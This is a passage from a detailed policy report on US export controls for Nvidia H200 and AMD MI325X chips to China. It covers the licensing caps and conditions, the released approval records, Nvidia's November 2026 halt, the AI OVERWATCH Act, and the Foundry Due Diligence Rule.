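That total depends on two assumptions. CNAS did not have separate sales figures for the H200, so it took an estimate of 4.3 million for Nvidia's whole Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and judged from the launch dates that about 2 million were H200s. It based the 85 per cent on America's share of all AI computing power outside China, which may differ from America's share of H200 purchases. Every 5 percentage points of error in that figure would move the cap by 50,000 chips. Nvidia must give BIS the actual number, so the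 government should know the cap much more precisely than outsiders.

Other estimates differ mostly because of their assumptions. McGuire gets about 1 million by assuming that all 2 million H200s went to the United States. IAPS starts from the CNAS figure but expects the cap to grow by 150,000 chips a quarter before levelling off, while CNAS expects little growth because American buyers have moved to newer chips. CNAS calculates that China could buy the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if officials also approved the H100 and every other eligible chip.

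Counting sales from launch makes the 50 per cent cap more generous than it sounds. Nvidia's American sales from 2024 and 2025 already count, so it does not have to sell two H200s in America this year for each one it sends to China. The cap also never falls, because chips still count after their owners retire them. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, note that American data centres are already retiring H200s.

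For a single version of a chip, a cap on total TPP and a cap on the number of chips allow the same sales. They can differ if BIS treats several versions as one product. The H200 NVL is slower than the standard H200, with a TPP of 13,368, so a TPP cap equal to 850,000 standard H200s would allow about 1,007,000 H200 NVLs. The regulation identifies each product by its technical figures, which suggests that each version should have its own cap.

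A larger uncertainty is whether the cap covers all sales to China or each licence separately. The law firm Covington (2026) describes it as a limit on chips exported "under the license". On that reading, two exporters, or one exporter with two licences, could send half under each licence. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to "aggregate shipments of the product to China and Macau", which suggests one shared limit, and a cap would serve little purpose if each licence had its own.

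An application that exceeds the cap goes back to the presumption of denial, but BIS can still approve it, so exceeding the cap does not in itself make a sale illegal. CNAS therefore treats the cap as a statement of current policy that the administration can change or set aside.

### The buyer and its customers

Under item (iv), the applicant confirms that the chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. No party to the sale may be on the Entity List or under certain Treasury sanctions, and none of these excluded parties may use the chips remotely.

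BIS can check names against the lists in minutes, but deciding who counts as a military end user is harder. McGuire notes that the most likely buyers include Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, which have documented relationships with China's military and security services. The US Department of Defense has put Tencent on its list of "Chinese Military Companies", but the rule does not refer to that list, so being on it does not automatically disqualify Tencent. In a study cited by CNAS, nearly three quarters of the companies that had won more than one AI-related contract from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership.

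Items (v) and (vi) concern the buyer's own customers. The buyer describes its know-your-customer (KYC) procedures for keeping out excluded users, and the applicant passes the description to BIS. Item (v) does not require records showing that the buyer follows them.

The applicant must list the intended remote end users, who would rent the chips as a cloud service, if they are in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. Remote end users elsewhere must also be listed if their headquarters or ultimate parent is in one of those places.

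The regulation does not specify what each entry in the customer list should contain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reads it as calling for legal names, addresses, ownership and any intermediaries. BIS could check those details against company registers and its own lists. But a cloud company gains and loses customers every day, and this paragraph of the regulation sets no schedule for updates, so the list may be out of date within months.

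Item (vii) applies if the buyer or end user provides cloud computing, and it covers what customers make with the chips. The applicant must verify, through the buyer if necessary, that the cloud company or its customers:

- will keep to the restrictions on military and listed parties
- will not transfer the weights of a model trained on the chips to any end user not disclosed on the licence, unless BIS authorises it
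- will not give an excluded party remote access, directly or indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips

The second promise could have a large effect because publishing a model's weights for anyone to download transfers them to users whom no licence could name in advance. Read literally, the rule would bar a Chinese company from renting H200s to train an open-weight model unless BIS agreed. The third promise would cover a military unit that uses an ordinary commercial chatbot if the developer trained it on rented H200s.

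A company that buys H200s only for its own use, not to rent out, appears to fall outside item (vii). It would still have to keep the chips from military use, but the rule places no separate limit on where it sends its trained models. This gap is odd because a trained model can be as useful to an army as access to the chips.

Checking these promises would require seeing inside Chinese networks. Model weights are a computer file, so they can be copied without a physical shipment for customs to inspect. IAPS doubts that BIS could detect a transfer, and cites a description of BIS's enforcement as running on "Google searches and Microsoft Excel". CNAS adds that Chinese law requires companies to assist the military and security services, so a cloud company may be unable to refuse them as customers or report them.

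Item (viii) requires the applicant to describe the buyer's physical security. The rule sets no minimum standard for locks, guards or stock records, so reviewers must decide what is good enough. Inspectors could check the description against the building if they were allowed in, but physical security protects against theft by outsiders and does little to stop an owner who wants to move the chips.

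### The testing laboratory

Item (ix) requires the applicant to confirm that an independent laboratory will review every shipment before export, and to give BIS the laboratory's name and American address. This is the easiest of the nine items to check, because the chips are still in the United States.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there. No company based in China, Macau or another Country Group D:5 country may control it, even through a parent. The laboratory cannot own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or gain anything from the export except its testing fee. It also needs the expertise to confirm TPP, total DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity. The regulation does not list the fifth technical figure, power consumption, among those to be confirmed.

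Even under these conditions, the laboratory still depends partly on the exporter, which chooses it and can switch to another. BIS can revoke the laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, by letter to an exporter or by notice on the BIS website. Every exporter using that laboratory then loses access to case-by-case review until it tells BIS that it has found a qualified replacement.

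The laboratory may test a representative sample of each batch, but it must choose the sample itself. BIS sets no sample size. If every chip in a shipment were faster than the exporter had declared, any sample would reveal it. If only 100 chips in a shipment of 10,000 were faster, a random sample of 50 would miss all of them about 60 per cent of the time, and a sample of 300 about 5 per cent of the time.

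If the chips perform at or below the stated figures, the laboratory certifies this to the exporter, which must send the certificate to BIS before shipping. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the press release for the rule, describes the test as verifying "performance and security". But the regulation requires the laboratory to confirm only the chip's technical capabilities and functions, and contains no separate security test.

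### The 25 per cent tariff

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States for testing before it can send them to China. A direct sale from Taiwan would face the presumption of denial. On January 14, 2026, the day after BIS released the rule, Trump imposed a 25 per cent tariff that applies when the chips enter the United States.

The White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* exempts imports from duty if they are for American data centres, repairs, research, start-ups, public agencies or several other domestic uses. It does not exempt chips that enter the country for testing and then leave again. It also rules out drawback, the refund of duty that importers can often claim when they re-export goods.

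The tariff applies to chips within two narrow ranges, which White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* sets out:

| TPP | Total DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Chip in this range |
|---|---|---|
| above 14,000 and below 17,500 | above 4,500 and below 5,000 | H200 (15,832 and 4,800) |
| above 20,800 and below 21,100 | above 5,800 and below 6,200 | MI325X (20,918 and 6,000) |

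The H100's memory is too slow for the first range, so the chip is eligible for case-by-case review without being subject to the tariff. CNAS and IAPS both infer that officials intend to license only the two chips that bring in tariff revenue. If so, the ranges are flawed, because the H200 NVL's TPP, calculated from its data-sheet speed, is 632 points too low for the first range, and Nvidia could apply to sell it to China without owing the tariff.

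IAPS estimates that the tariff could raise at most about $6.75 billion. For 900,000 chips, that implies a price of $30,000 and a duty of $7,500 per chip. The Shanghai order would cost $300 million, plus a $75 million tariff.

ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* suggests that the government chose an import tariff to get around the 2018 Act's ban on licence fees. The tariff has a clearer legal basis than the 15 per cent share of H20 revenue because the President imposed it under section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which allows him to restrict imports that threaten national security.

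A court might still object to the tariff. Its stated aim is to reduce American dependence on imported chips, but because of the exemptions, it falls largely on chips that Americans will never use. In effect, it is close to an export tax, which the Constitution forbids. IAPS thinks the arrangement may not survive a legal challenge, but notes that Nvidia and AMD are unlikely to bring one because they gain from the sales.

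### The cost of applying

BIS estimates that the rule will add 28.3 hours of paperwork a year. That is about 17 minutes for each of the 100 extra applications it forecast, well below the 29.7 minutes it allows for the general form alone. BIS expects only a "minimal increase" in paperwork from reporting the laboratory's results.

An exporter also has to reconstruct a chip's American sales since launch, analyse its supply chain and hire a laboratory, each of which takes longer than 17 minutes. ArentFox Schiff expects applications from exporters "with the courage and wherewithal to apply", and the work involved favours a company of Nvidia's size over a small distributor.

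### Strict terms and weak enforcement

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, justified the rule partly by arguing that export controls should evolve as technology changes. He also said controlled H200 sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". BIS says the disclosures are meant to help it track what is exported, keep China's computing capacity from exceeding America's, and prevent Chinese orders from taking up factory capacity that American buyers need.

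*Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, supports the sales for a related reason. It argues that Nvidia had already moved on to better chips and that the American ban was helping Beijing get Chinese companies to buy from domestic suppliers.

Critics mostly accept that the conditions are sensible in principle. IAPS calls the requirements "sound" but argues that BIS has almost no leverage once the chips are in China. Nvidia cannot switch off an H200 remotely. Refusing future licences would not worry a buyer that had already received several hundred thousand chips in one sale. CNAS calls the safeguards "almost entirely unenforceable".

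That criticism is strongest for items (iv) to (viii), where the information belongs to Chinese companies. It is weaker for the first three because Nvidia and AMD are American companies whose records investigators can demand. A false statement can also void a licence and expose the exporter to penalties. BIS could gain some leverage over buyers by licensing small batches and approving each one only if the buyer complied with the terms of the last, which the rule allows but does not require.

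Tang and Tran argue that each new KYC condition adds to the counterintelligence worries of the buyer's government and gives it another reason to build its own chips. A Chinese cloud company that completes item (vi) gives the US government a list of its customers. As BIS checks such lists more thoroughly, the H200 becomes less attractive, which weakens the argument that sales will keep China dependent on American technology.

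Much therefore depends on how officials use their discretion. Mayer Brown expected BIS to receive at least $10 million in its 2026 budget to enforce end-use and end-user restrictions on advanced chips. In July 2026 BIS was asking Congress to double its budget for the following year, according to the Office of Rep. Young Kim (2026). At a hearing that month, Kessler (2026) told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that earlier officials had "rubber-stamped" licences for sensitive technology. But according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Kessler had pressed his own staff to approve H200 sales faster.

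## What happened to the H200 licences

By May 11, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies in China, but none had shipped. The buyers also needed their own government's permission to import the chips, and Beijing was slow to give it. Deliveries had reached only a fraction of the approved number when Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China in November.

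### The released records

Export licensing files are normally secret, but on November 19, 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to publish some of them. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) describes the release as the most detailed in the history of the 2018 Act. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) accompanied an earlier committee document that broke down licensing data for Chinese companies on the Entity List.

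The new figures come from a BIS summary dated May 11, 2026. According to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), the summary covers applications to sell the H200 and AMD's MI325X to China between December 2025 and May 2026. Exporters asked to sell 3,444,160 chips. BIS approved 21 applications for 879,868 chips, about a quarter of the number requested, and marked them "Approved, not shipped".

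The requested total probably overstates what Chinese companies expected to receive. It is well above the 2 million H200s that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) estimated Nvidia had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. Nvidia filed one application, for 445,000 H200s for Tencent, on December 19, 2025, more than three weeks before BIS released the terms of the policy, including the 50 per cent cap. If an exporter refiled an application that BIS had returned, the total may also count the same order twice. The 2.56 million chips without approval include any that BIS refused, cut from an order or sent back, and any still under review in May.

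The approved total is very close to the cap as CNAS estimated it. CNAS's figures allowed Nvidia to send 850,000 H200s to China, and AMD to send MI325Xs with the computing power of about 41,000 H200s. Converting AMD's allowance into actual MI325Xs gives:

41,000 × 15,832 ÷ 20,918 = about 31,000

850,000 + 31,000 = 881,000

The match with 879,868 is partly luck, because CNAS's estimate could easily be wrong by 50,000 chips. The match still suggests that BIS treated the cap as a single limit on all sales to China, and that approvals had nearly reached that limit by May.

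Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) reports that Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told CNBC that approving about one in four requested chips did not look like approving everything "willy nilly". But if one cap covered all sales, BIS could not have approved much more than a quarter of them without exceeding it, however closely it examined the buyers.

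### The approved buyers

The committee gave totals for four companies. Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) notes that all four are on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of approved chips |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent and its subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
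| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| All other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |

Other companies may be larger buyers than these four. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters that the Commerce Department had cleared around ten Chinese companies by May, and that sources named ByteDance as one of them. If there were exactly ten, the other six would have averaged about 101,000 chips each, more than Alibaba.

Tencent's total is exactly twice Alibaba's, so BIS may have used 75,000 chips as a standard size for a large licence and granted one each to Tencent and a subsidiary. Together, the two licences would have given Tencent's group about a third of what Nvidia had requested for it in December.

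Some of the buyers joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to a Bloomberg Law report that Inquisitr cites. The Pentagon had already listed Tencent in January 2025, so the later additions are probably among Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. McGuire, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations analysis of the January 2026 rule, found it "astonishing" that listed companies accounted for over 30 per cent of the chips. The four together make up 30.9 per cent of the approvals, but if only Tencent was on the list when BIS decided, listed companies received 17 per cent.

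That list has no force under the January 2026 rule, but the Department of Defense keeps it and also reviews chip licence applications. BIS could approve Tencent's purchases only if Defense did not object or was overruled.

Nvidia also named several companies in its applications that the committee suspects of being fronts for chip smuggling. J News Network lists Maginfra of Beijing, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems, all of which appeared on more than one application. The committee believes Nvidia intended to use such companies to help sell chips to other Chinese buyers. Inquisitr cites a November report in The New York Times that the offices of Maginfra and New Matrix were empty and that both firms were linked to sanctioned companies. Neither company replied to CNBC's questions.

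Brian Mast, the Republican chair of the committee, called both firms "fake companies". He said it would be a tremendous concern "if BIS approved" sales to them, which leaves open whether it did.

### How closely BIS examined the applications

Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the committee. The rating was the same for Tencent, a household name in China, as for companies that reporters could not find operating at their offices, so it could not help a reviewer tell one sale from another.

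Nearly three months after Trump's December 8 announcement, David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House hearing that the department had not yet approved any H200 sales, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* reported. BIS must therefore have approved all 21 applications in roughly the eleven weeks before May 11.

This timing fits The Information's account of Kessler pressing BIS staff to speed up approvals, but does not confirm it, because BIS could also have spent the winter working out how to apply a new rule and then cleared a batch of similar applications together.

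In response to the committee's release, a BIS spokesperson told CNBC that decisions involve "consultation among multiple U.S. Government agencies", and the Commerce Department pointed to the extra security requirements in the January 2026 rule. Neither statement addresses the alleged pressure on staff. Nvidia's spokesperson, John Rizzo, said the review took more than half a year and ended in approvals with "strict conditions and limited volumes".

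Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, thought BIS had approved the sales "with little scrutiny". In July he had criticised the department for adding no Chinese companies to an export control list since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade. If he meant the Entity List, the gap matters for the H200 licences, because the applicant's certification about listed parties screens out fewer buyers when BIS stops adding names. The certification also doesn't screen out a newly created company, which won't yet be on any list.

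The uniform risk ratings and the suspect intermediaries are better evidence of weak checking than the pace of approvals, because they concern what the applicants told BIS about their customers. Nvidia would have had to vouch for those customers no matter how long the review took.

### China's import permission

H200s licensed for export by the United States also needed China's approval to enter the country. Beijing had already discouraged purchases of the H20, and it decided on H200 imports case by case. Patrick Moorhead, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told CNBC that the lack of Chinese authorisation had limited sales.

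In July, Kessler told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that shipments had begun but there had been "very few". He also said the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. That month, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that more buyers were receiving licences while deliveries remained negligible. BIS may therefore have approved more than 879,868 chips by now.

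James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August under Chinese import licences. Kessler may have been counting chips that had left the United States but had not yet cleared Chinese customs. James puts each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, less than the 150,000 in the US records for Tencent and its subsidiaries.

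China required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland. With an allowance of 100,000 chips, each company could put fewer than 50,000 in mainland data centres.

This condition is hard to reconcile with the American rule, which keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China and Macau. A Tencent data centre in Malaysia would satisfy the Chinese condition, but BIS would lean towards refusing the licence. Hong Kong might satisfy both governments because US export rules treat it as part of China, but it has little room for large data centres. A buyer with a US licence for 100,000 chips could therefore have nowhere to put more than half of them.

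The two governments also limited the same sales for different reasons. American officials wanted Chinese companies to depend on American chips without getting too many of them. Beijing wanted its companies to have enough computing power but still have a reason to buy from Chinese chipmakers. Either government could hold back sales that the other had approved, so the number of chips delivered depended on which one was stricter at the time.

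### Nvidia's sales and the November halt

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Hopper is the generation that includes the H200. These sales were about 40 times the $60 million Nvidia had reported from H20 licences by January.

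An estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy implies a price of $30,000 per H200, at which $2.4 billion would buy about 80,000 of them. That is 9 per cent of the chips BIS had approved by May and 2.3 per cent of those that exporters had requested. The true number of chips would be higher if some were H20s, which are cheaper. A 25 per cent tariff on the full sale price would have brought the US government $600 million, compared with the institute's estimated maximum of $6.75 billion.

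Nvidia stopped the sales almost as soon as they became significant. On November 17, its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China" and left such sales out of the company's forecast. She did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. In later statements, Nvidia confirmed the halt but gave no reason.

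In the week before her announcement, Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after reports about his personal conduct, including a relationship with the head of a company that US authorities were investigating over chip smuggling. On November 16, BIS issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips in data centres in third countries. On the day of the halt, Nvidia also announced a board committee to oversee export controls and national security policy, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

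Jones's remark is the closest thing to an official reason, but it does not show which of these events mattered. The new rule could have had a direct effect if Chinese buyers had planned to use part of their allowance abroad. A simpler possibility is that the political risk had come to outweigh the revenue. Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, and those shipments exposed Nvidia to questions about every customer it had named.

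The halt seems to have outlasted Huang's absence. He was back as chief executive by December 3, when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee. The next day Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia was still telling investors to expect no revenue from China. The halt covers only Nvidia. AMD, whose MI325X was also approved, responded to the release of the records by saying it complies with US export law.

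### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Congress began responding before BIS had approved any H200 sales. On December 19, 2025, the day Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 chips to Tencent, Mast introduced a bill to let Congress review such licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America’s Technological Dominance* (2025) compares this power to the one Congress has had over foreign arms sales since 1976. The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 on January 21, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

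In June, Mast offered a version as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That text, Mast (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, divides data-centre chips into two classes:

- Covered chips need a licence that Congress can review. They include chips under ECCN 3A090 and any chip with a total DRAM bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, an interconnect bandwidth of at least 1,100, or a sum of the two of at least 1,700.

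- BIS must refuse every licence for a restricted chip. A covered chip is restricted if its TPP is 21,000 or more, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density at least 21. Much lower limits apply to chips first marketed after January 1, 2026. For these, a TPP of 4,800 is enough, or less with a high enough density.

The H20 has a low TPP but is covered because its memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second. The H200 has a performance density of about 19, so it is covered but not restricted. The B200 is restricted because of its TPP. The lower limits for new chips would prevent Nvidia from designing another product just under a TPP of 21,000. A new chip with exactly the H20's specifications would still avoid the ban, though Congress could review its sale.

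Before approving a covered chip, BIS would have to send one committee in each chamber the application and the proposed licence, and then wait 30 days. The wait would be 60 days for anything sent between July 10 and September 7, a period that includes the summer recess. BIS would also have to certify that:

- it has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the end user has not supported, and will not support, the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern
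- the sale will not reduce the availability of chips, or of components such as high-bandwidth memory, to American users
- the sale will not weaken the American lead in installed computing power
- the sale will not harm national security

The certifications must include the supporting analysis. The January 2026 rule requires the exporter to vouch for most of these points, whereas the Act would also make government officials accountable for them, including the buyer's relations with China's military.

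Congress could then block the sale with a joint resolution. Such a resolution needs the President's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto, so Congress could rarely stop a sale the President wanted. The certifications could be a greater obstacle. To approve a sale to Tencent, BIS would have to state that the government had no information indicating that Tencent supports China's military, even though the Pentagon lists it as a Chinese military company.

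The June text would also terminate every existing licence for covered chips. It would bar new licences until 14 days after the Commerce Department gave Congress a strategy on AI competition with China, and it sets no deadline for that strategy.

The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that the House had included the Act in its final version of the defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass new controls within days. The measure aims to block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Congress would have 30 days to stop a licence for other advanced chips, according to Faisal. If the final law keeps the June clause on existing licences, it will cancel any remaining H200 approvals.

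### The dispute over congressional review

Mast argues for the bill by comparing chips to weapons. He told the committee in January that if chips were only for video games, he would have no business deciding who could buy them, but that the bill was "about the future of military warfare". Meeks preferred an outright ban on H200 sales and had introduced his own bill to impose one, but he supported Mast's bill because it would at least delay the sales and let Congress examine them.

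The bill's main opponent was David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI. He endorsed a claim on social media that the bill would make it harder for Trump to position the United States against China. Reuters reported that a coordinated media campaign had attacked the bill, and one source thought the campaign had improved the bill's chances. Other critics argued that the H200 was not the most advanced chip and that selling it kept Beijing dependent on American technology, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

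Sacks's objection has some merit because presidents do use chip sales as bargaining tools. Trump offered the H200 after a summit with China's leader, Xi Jinping, and tied the H20 to a trade truce. An offer is worth less to Beijing if Congress can delay or cancel it. But a sale made to secure a trade concession may also receive a less strict security review, which is one reason to want a second reviewer.

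Darrell Issa, a Republican who voted "present", said that "Congress is not a good regulator" and worried that review at the end of the process would hold up production. The delay looks modest, since 30 days would add about a sixth to a process that took Nvidia more than half a year. The workload is a bigger concern, because the committees have far fewer specialists than BIS and the agencies that advise it. At the pace BIS set in the spring, the committees would have received about two applications a week, each with several certifications and a technical assessment.

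Earlier access would have helped most with the suspect intermediaries. The committee published the names of Maginfra and New Matrix six months after the date of BIS's summary. Under the Act, the committee would have received each application at least 30 days before approval and had time to ask who those companies were. The yearly report that Congress already receives would not have helped, because it covers only listed buyers.

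A year earlier, Nvidia had helped defeat a related measure, the Gain AI Act, which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling abroad. Congress dropped it from the previous defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, also leads the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate. At the December hearing, he accused Huang of spending $5 million to oppose the earlier bill and now claiming to support it. Huang said he did not recall the comment.

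The June text also addresses the argument about dependence. It requires Commerce to determine, in the strategy it must write, whether China would cut back its own chip programme if its companies could buy American chips.

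## Contract chipmakers that must vouch for their customers

Nvidia designed the H200, so it can tell BIS exactly what the chip does. The company that manufactures a chip often knows much less about it. Most designers of advanced chips have no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a contract manufacturer such as TSMC or South Korea's Samsung. The foundry forms the circuits on discs of silicon called wafers. A packager then cuts each wafer into pieces called dies and mounts one or more of them in a protective package, sometimes with memory.

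A foundry may not know how powerful the finished chip will be, or whether its customer is ordering on someone else's behalf. In 2024 TSMC learned that a die it had made was reportedly inside a Huawei AI processor, although it could not lawfully supply Huawei without a US licence. The US Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule, which requires foundries to treat every advanced logic chip as a controlled data-centre chip until a trusted company vouches for it.

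### The TSMC dies in Huawei's processors

The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. TSMC is Taiwanese, but the EAR also cover some foreign-made goods produced with American technology, software or equipment, which advanced foundries depend on.

TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes electronics apart to study them, found the TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B. It told TSMC before publishing, and TSMC notified the US Commerce Department, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported in October.

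Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose TSMC-made chip matched the one in the Huawei processor. TechSpot reports that two unnamed people told Reuters that Huawei had given its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. Heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators* adds that Sophgo had submitted a detailed investigation report in its defence.

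TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to China, and in January 2025 BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List. The physical evidence that TSMC made the die is strong, but the account of how the die reached Huawei depends on anonymous sources, and none of these reports shows that TSMC knew.

Huawei may have obtained up to two million dies from TSMC, according to an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Huawei's newer 910C combines two dies, so two million would be enough for a million 910Cs, the same number that the Institute for Progress thought Huawei might have the parts to make.

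In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US rules allow fines of up to twice the value of the unlawful sales, so a $1 billion fine would require unlawful sales of at least $500 million, or $250 a die if two million dies were sold. In 2023 BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for shipping more than $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

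### Why the earlier warning sign failed

BIS had already tried to help foundries spot such orders. Under its October 2023 rule, a product that would contain both more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory raised a "red flag." A foundry that saw this combination had to investigate before shipping.

The H100, which has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, shows how much this missed. A chip of the same efficiency with 50 billion transistors would have:

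15,832 × 50 ÷ 80 = 9,895

That is twice the 3A090.a limit, yet an order for a chip with just under 50 billion transistors raised no flag. BIS (2025) also described how customers might order modest dies from a foundry and then have a packager combine them into a much more powerful chip.

Inspecting the design was not a reliable safeguard either. A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's confidential files, and BIS acknowledged that estimating performance from a design file is difficult. BIS instead based the new rule on the production process, which the foundry always knows, and the number of transistors, which the foundry and the packager can work out together.

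### The presumption and the ways to overcome it

The Foundry Due Diligence Rule took effect on January 16, 2025, and companies had to comply from January 31. It covers logic chips, which process data rather than store it, if the foundry makes them at the "16/14 nanometre node" or a more advanced one. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean newer and denser chips. The rule also covers any logic chip whose transistors rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat.

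A foundry or packager that wants to export such a chip must presume that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centres. The presumption covers a very wide range of chips, because recent phone and laptop processors use the same manufacturing technology as AI chips. It applies only to foundries and packagers, so a phone company selling finished phones can ignore it.

The rule originally gave foundries and packagers three ways to overcome the presumption:

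| Who vouches for the chip | What that company attests | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | TPP and performance density are below the 3A090.a limits | BIS has approved the designer, or it qualifies as "authorised" |
| The foundry | Transistor count and memory are within the limits | The foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and Country Group D:5 |
| The packager | Transistor count and memory are within the limits | BIS has approved the packager |

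If nobody on this list can vouch for a chip, the customer's word is not enough. The foundry must follow the licence requirements for a 3A090.a chip, even if the chip is clearly a phone processor.

BIS began with 33 approved designers. Most are large American companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and a few are from Europe, Japan and Taiwan. Authorised designers are companies that BIS has not yet vetted but considers lower risk. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in Country Group A:1 or A:5, which consist mainly of US allies, and cannot have an ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. They must also let the foundry report their details to BIS.

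That was sufficient until April 13, 2026. Since then, the 2025 rule has also required a designer to have applied for approval, and the designer's authorised status ends 180 days after the application.

The transistor limits rise over time for chips without high-bandwidth memory:

| Year of shipment | With high-bandwidth memory | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion |
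| 2027 | below 30 billion | below 35 billion |
| 2028 | below 30 billion | below 30 billion, read literally |
| 2029 onwards | below 30 billion | below 40 billion |

The drop in 2028 looks like a drafting mistake. The regulation sets the 35 billion limit for shipments "completed in 2027" and the 40 billion limit for those in 2029 or later, but doesn't mention 2028. BIS presumably meant the 35 billion limit to cover both 2027 and 2028.

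Nobody has to count individual transistors. For each advanced die in the package, the company multiplies the die's area by the number of transistors that the process can fit into a square millimetre, and then adds up the results:

transistor count = sum of (process density × die area)

The foundry knows both figures without opening the design file, and a customer cannot lower the result by lying about the circuits. Designers often add non-functional "dummy" transistors to make manufacturing more even, and SIA (2025), the American semiconductor trade association, asked BIS to leave these out of the count. The formula still counts the area they occupy.

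### What a small designer has to file

Suppose a 40-person company in Munich designs a driver-assistance chip for cars. TSMC will make it in Taiwan, ASE, a large Taiwanese packager, will package it, and the finished chips will go to a circuit-board factory in Malaysia. The die measures 120 square millimetres, the process fits 100 million transistors into each of them, and the chip performs 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second:

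Transistors: 120 × 100 million = 12 billion

TPP: 100 × 8 = 800

The chip is well below every limit, but TSMC's process is more advanced than 16 nanometres, so TSMC starts by presuming that the chip is a controlled AI processor.

The Munich company could vouch for the chip itself by applying to become an approved designer. It would have to give BIS:

- its names, addresses, owners, subsidiaries and joint ventures, and any relationship with a government or military organisation
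- a list of the advanced chips it expects to design, with their classifications, performance and intended uses
- an account of how it keeps records, and a signed promise to follow the rules
- its agreement to on-site reviews by US officials

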